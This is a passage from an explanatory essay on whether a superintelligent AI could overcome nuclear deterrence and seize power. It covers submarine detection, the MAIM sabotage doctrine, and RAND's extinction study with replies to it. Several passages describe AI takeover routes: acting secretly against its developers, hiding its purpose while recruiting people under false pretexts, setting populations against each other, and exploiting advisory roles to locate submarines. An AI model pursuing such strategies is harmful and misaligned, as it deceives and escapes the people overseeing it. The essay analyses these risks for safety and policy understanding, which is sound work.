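To defeat such a country by force, an AI would have to disable missiles in hardened silos, missiles on trucks that keep moving, bombers, and submarines that hide for months at a time. It would have to do this almost simultaneously, because a land-based missile can reach the other side of the world in about half an hour and its owner might fire as soon as radar showed an attack coming. Cutting communications might not be enough either, since British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the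 government no longer exists.

Even a very good attack can leave a survivor. Suppose ten submarines are at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one before it fires. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so there is a 40% chance that at least one survives. A single American submarine can carry about 90 warheads. To be 95% sure of getting all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5% for each. A method that reliably finds one submarine may well find the others, which would improve the odds, but a mistake in the method could equally miss all ten.

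Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater quickly absorbs light and radio waves. Searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are very quiet. A listening device that could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away would cover about 314 square kilometres, so watching a tenth of the world's ocean would take about 115,000 devices. Better software can reduce that number by picking out fainter sounds. But for now, the laws of physics make submarines hard to detect, according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026).

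In November 2025, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for 80,000 Hours. In Rodriguez's summary, they think AI can give a country only limited dominance as long as its nuclear rivals have a secure second strike. On this view, whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence matters more than how much it strengthens an economy or an ordinary army.

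Others think a large enough lead in AI would remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, leaving the loser at the winner's mercy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons would give a country little more than time. The country could use that time to make its weapons harder to destroy, the essay argues, but without comparable AI it would fall behind and eventually lose its power.

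The obstacle is largely the number of listening devices needed. For an AI with an industrial explosion behind it, 115,000 would not be many, though building them, spreading them across the ocean and keeping them working without anyone asking what they were for might take years. An AI with no more industry than today's would probably find it impossible.

Weak deterrence could be dangerous even if no AI ever attacked. Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to connect AI to their nuclear forces in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A country that feared losing its weapons in minutes might let a computer decide when to launch them.

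Deterrence also works differently against a misaligned AI than against a government, because the AI might have no cities or citizens it wants to keep. If it acted through hacked computers or hired people, its victims might not know whom to strike. But most of its power stations and data centres would be close to places that nuclear weapons already target, so it would have a lot to lose from a nuclear war until it had protected or replaced them.

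### Sabotage before the lead grows

Countries might sabotage a rival's AI before it was strong enough to threaten their submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that they would. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI could hack the project, damage its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every country knew this, none would have much reason to try. They stress that they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

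Data centres are much easier to attack than submarines. A large one uses as much power as a city, shows up clearly on satellite images and can't move. But the threat of attack works only if rivals notice the danger in time and agree on what would justify an attack. Satellite images can't show when a model becomes able to win a war. If an AI went from ordinary to superhuman in a few weeks, rivals might still be arguing about the evidence.

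How well MAIM would work therefore depends on how fast conversion is. If a superintelligence needed three years to build decisive weapons, its rivals would have that long to spot the factories being built and destroy them. If it needed a week, they would have to attack before they had proof, and fear of being too late might make them attack a harmless project. The threat is also aimed at governments, so it might not restrain an AI acting secretly against its own developers. If people found out, though, the same weapons could destroy the computers it ran on.

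### RAND's study of extinction

An AI that simply wanted everyone dead wouldn't have to win a war in the usual sense. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop Cold War nuclear strategy, examined whether one could do it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

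The researchers started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined what an AI could do with each of three existing dangers.

| Scenario | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Using all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be a catastrophe but would most likely leave survivors |
| Engineered diseases | Possible in principle, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 |
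| Deliberate warming of the planet | Possible in principle, if an AI could make and release enormous amounts of very powerful greenhouse gases |

They couldn't rule out extinction, but they concluded that it would be immensely difficult for an AI to cause. The AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and survive once the people were gone. It would also need a lot of time, during which people might notice and respond.

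The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once humans had lost control, they would probably never get it back, so the AI would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons, giving them a false reason, or set one part of the population against another, as governments with very simple technology have done in past genocides.

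This is a good reply, and it limits what the RAND study can tell us about takeover. The 800,000 survivors in the disease scenario would mean that humanity had not gone extinct, but they would be too scattered to stop a takeover. The study's list of requirements is more useful, because most takeover scenarios also require an AI to control physical systems, hide from people and survive without them. None of these depends mainly on inventing a better weapon.

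### Opponents who can't keep up

In most of these cases the two sides were about equally clever. Soviet physicists could understand an American bomb, and Ukrainian engineers can work out how a Russian drone works by taking it apart. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be far more intelligent than humans can fairly object that these cases are a poor guide to what it could do.

If one side introduces a new weapon every six weeks and the other takes six weeks to counter it, the other side faces an average of one uncountered weapon at any time. If an AI introduced one every week and people took 24 weeks to understand and counter each, they would face 24 at once, and the combination might be much worse than any of them alone. That assumes the AI could manufacture a new weapon every week. If its factories could make only one at a time and needed six weeks for each, people would face four.

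Better weapons can make a battle very one-sided while hardly shortening the time needed to prepare for it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 of its opponents in a morning and lost 48 men. But the campaign had begun two and a half years earlier, and the army spent much of that time building a railway across the desert to bring up its guns and supplies.

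Winning the battle may not bring lasting control, either. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban out of Kabul in about five weeks. Twenty years later the Americans left and the Taliban returned to power. An AI that needed people to work for it might have similar trouble, but one that had its own robots and didn't care whether people lived would not have to govern anyone.

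Both of these wars were unequal mainly in wealth and weapons. No army has ever fought an enemy that surpassed it in intelligence as much as adults surpass small children. Such a gap would matter most in the parts of war that depend on thinking, such as deception, choosing allies and predicting what the other side will do. These might be the only parts that mattered if superhuman AIs were already advising the governments that people relied on for protection. For example, an AI that planned a navy's submarine patrols could locate the submarines without searching the ocean.
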